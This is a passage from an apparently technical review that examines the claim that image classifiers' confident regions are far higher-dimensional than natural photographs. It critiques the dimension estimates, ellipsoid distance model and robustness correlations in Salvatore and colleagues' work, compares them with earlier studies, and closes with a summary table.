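The two-nearest-neighbour method divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. On a d-dimensional surface, this ratio exceeds μ with probability μ^(−d). The median ratio is 1.035 if d is 20 and 1.0014 if d is 500. The method underestimates high dimensions, as the earlier neighbour-distance method does, so Salvatore and colleagues treat their results for networks as lower bounds.

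| Images and network | Participation ratio, photographs | Participation ratio, network | Two-neighbour estimate, photographs | Two-neighbour estimate, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary residual network (n = 3,072) | about 10 | about 3,060 | about 20 | at least 500 |
| CIFAR-10 cats, CLIP (n = 3,072) | 10 | 2,650 | 21 | at least 412 |
| Rooms and scenes, CLIP (n = 150,528) | about 20 | over 135,000 | about 45 | at least 3,450 |
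| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 (n = 150,528) | about 20 | over 130,000 | – | – |

They call the gap "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. But they did not measure volumes, and a set can have full dimension and almost no volume, such as a ball of radius 0.1 in 3,072 dimensions.

### The ellipsoid calculation

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the perceptual manifold with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random among the possible images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

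(n − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. Two random images are n/6 apart in squared distance, or 512 for CIFAR-10. The term (n − d)/6 is the part of that distance in directions where the ellipsoid has no extent. The other term is zero unless the ellipsoid is too short to reach the image in its own directions.

They drew the semi-axes at random between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. For d = 20, √(d/6) is 1.8, far below R, so the squared distance is (3,072 − 20)/6, or 509. For d = 3,060, the squared distance is 2 + (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 13.

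The paper instead gives a squared distance of about 50 for an ellipsoid of full dimension. The formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere of radius R, which understates the effect of its short axes, but solving for the nearest point of an ellipsoid with these axes still gives only about 52. A high-dimensional region is therefore much closer to a random image than a low-dimensional one is. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, about four times the usual CIFAR-10 attack limit, so the ellipsoid model does not explain why real adversarial perturbations are so small.

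### Eighteen networks

If the size of these regions causes vulnerability, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional regions that are further from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. As accuracy under attack rose from 0 to over 70 percent, the participation ratio fell from about 3,060 to about 250, and the two-neighbour estimate fell to about 150. The squared distance from a noise image to the region rose from nearly zero to about 600. They report a clear negative correlation between dimension and robustness but don't give a coefficient. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

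Samples from most of the networks looked like noise. In one of the most robust networks, the regions for horse, dog and deer had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, and the samples showed recognisable animals.

The correlation is not strict. One network classified 43 percent of images correctly under attack, although the participation ratios of its regions ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. The correlation also doesn't establish causation. Adversarial training is the main defence among RobustBench networks, and it could separately increase robustness and change the regions. A direct test would shrink the regions by some other method and then attack the network.

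High-dimensional regions do not always make a classifier vulnerable. The classifier from the earlier example, which uses only the position along a line of data, has no off-manifold adversarial examples. But in 3,072 dimensions, sampling its regions from noise would give a participation ratio close to the maximum, because the ascent would leave the other 3,071 coordinates unchanged. So robustness does not generally require dimensional alignment, although alignment may matter for the networks people train on photographs.

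### Noise left over from the starting images

The main objection is to how Salvatore and colleagues sampled the regions. They start from noise that varies equally in all 3,072 dimensions and stop the ascent as soon as the network is confident enough. If that takes only a tiny change, the samples are still essentially noise and keep its high dimension.

This seems to be what happened with the ordinary network. The participation ratio of a million images of pure noise would be about

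3,072 / (1 + 3,072/1,000,000) = 3,063,

almost the same as the 3,060 they measured. Three of their own results point the same way. The ascent hardly moved the images for the networks with the highest estimates. The samples from ordinary networks had the flat frequency spectrum of white noise. Their variance in each direction was around 0.1, close to the 1/12 of uniform noise. The figure of 3,060 therefore describes the starting images at least as much as the network.

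The underlying observation is still important. If a tiny change to almost any noise image can make a network confident that the image shows a cat, then the region of inputs it confidently classifies as cats passes close to most of the input space. But this finding is about distance, and the dimension estimate adds little to it.

Salvatore and colleagues ran a control in which the ascent started from photographs instead of noise. The distances from photographs to the region for trucks were slightly shorter than those from noise, but closely tracked them. This supports their use of noise to measure distance, but they did not report the dimension of the samples that started from photographs, so the control doesn't answer the objection about dimension.

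The robust networks' samples also started as noise, yet their participation ratio fell to about 250, so the starting noise does not force a high estimate. However, the ascent moved these images further than the typical distance between two noise images, so it could overwrite more of the noise. This may explain some of the correlation between dimension and distance. For example, adding an independent pattern with a total variance of 600, spread evenly over 200 directions, would lower the participation ratio of pure noise to about 380, although the noise would still fill every dimension.

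The confidence threshold of 90 percent adds to the problem. Robust networks typically give correctly classified photographs a confidence of 60 to 70 percent, while ordinary networks often give 95 percent or more. In a robust network, the ascent therefore has to continue well past the confidence the network gives real photographs.

The CLIP results answer the objection better. CLIP scores how well an image matches a caption, giving about 0.25 for noise and about 0.3 for ordinary photographs. Salvatore and colleagues continued the ascent to 0.6, so it could not stop after a trivial improvement, and the participation ratio for CIFAR-sized images was still 2,650. But in the experiments with larger images, a caption of random letters gave about the same dimension as a real one, so the estimate is weak evidence of what CLIP has learned about any particular concept.

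### An earlier measurement with the opposite trend

*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) had already measured such regions without starting from noise. Fort and Ganguli worked on both papers. The method starts at a training image from outside the target class and searches a random flat subspace through it for an input that the network assigns to that class. In an n-dimensional input space, a random d-dimensional subspace usually meets a flat region of dimension m if d + m is at least n. Fort and colleagues therefore estimated the region's dimension by finding the smallest d at which the search reached a probability of 50 percent and subtracting it from 3,072, the number of input dimensions.

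The result was above 3,000 for every CIFAR-10 class, regardless of the kind of starting image. This is stronger evidence that the regions are extensive than the figure of 3,060 from noise samples. But the measure also gives high values to harmless classifiers. A linear classifier with two classes divides the space in half, and if pixel values had no limits, a random line through an image would almost always reach the other half. Each region would count as having n − 1 dimensions, no matter how far it was from the data.

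Fort and colleagues also found the opposite relationship with robustness. Networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to Gaussian noise and 15 other kinds of image corruption. Larger training sets and wider networks raised the dimension, and training on random labels lowered it. The two papers may be compatible, because resisting corruption differs from resisting an attacker and the methods measure different things. Salvatore and colleagues do not cite Fort and colleagues' 2022 paper or explain the difference.

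### Photographs and what people recognise

The comparison with people is also uneven. Salvatore and colleagues counted every image that a network confidently assigns to a class, but for people they counted only natural photographs. People also recognise drawings, distorted pictures and noisy photographs.

If we shrink an ImageNet photograph of a cat to 56 × 56 pixels and fill the rest of the 224 × 224 image with uniform noise, most people would still see a cat. If the pixels in such shrunken photographs vary as much as the noise, and the photographs alone have a participation ratio of 20, the ratio for the whole images is about 5,000. That is still far below 130,000, so people and ordinary networks probably differ greatly. But 20 is not a fair estimate for everything people would call a cat, and the size of the gap is unknown.

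### The cases compared

The table lists the main cases and the conditions that affect how far their results apply to photographs. The last column shows whether each paper gave a random baseline.

| Work | Manifold | k | n | Model | Natural images | Random baseline reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanay and Griffin | Not estimated | – | 784 | Linear SVMs | Handwritten digits | No |
| Song and colleagues | Learned likelihoods | – | 3,072 | Image classifiers | Photographs | Yes, noisy copies |
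| Gilmer and colleagues, spheres | Known | 499 | 500 | ReLU and quadratic networks | No | No |
| Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, circles and planes | Known | 1 or 2 | up to 502 | Small networks, nearest neighbours | No | No |
| Stutz and colleagues, FONTS | Known | 6 | 784 | Convolutional networks | No | No |
| Stutz and colleagues, EMNIST and FashionMNIST | Learned | 10 | 784 | Convolutional networks | Characters and clothes | No |
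| Shamir and colleagues, artificial data | Known | 128 | 3,072 | Fully connected networks | No | Yes |
| Shamir and colleagues, images | Learned | 16 to 3,584 | 784 to 150,528 | Image classifiers | Digits and photographs | Yes |
| Kindermans and Staats | Known | up to 200 | 3,600 | Neural network | No | No |
| Amsaleg and colleagues | Not estimated | Varies by image | 128 to 9,408 features | Nearest neighbours | Features of photographs | No |
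| Godfrey and colleagues | Not estimated | – | 784 to 150,528 | Convolutional networks | Digits and photographs | Yes, every subspace is random |
| Salvatore and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Network's regions, sampled | 10 to 20 for photographs, 250 to 3,060 for networks | 3,072 | 18 image classifiers | Photographs, for comparison | Not for dimension |
| Paiton and colleagues | Not estimated | – | 3,072 | Residual networks | Photographs | Yes, for curvature |
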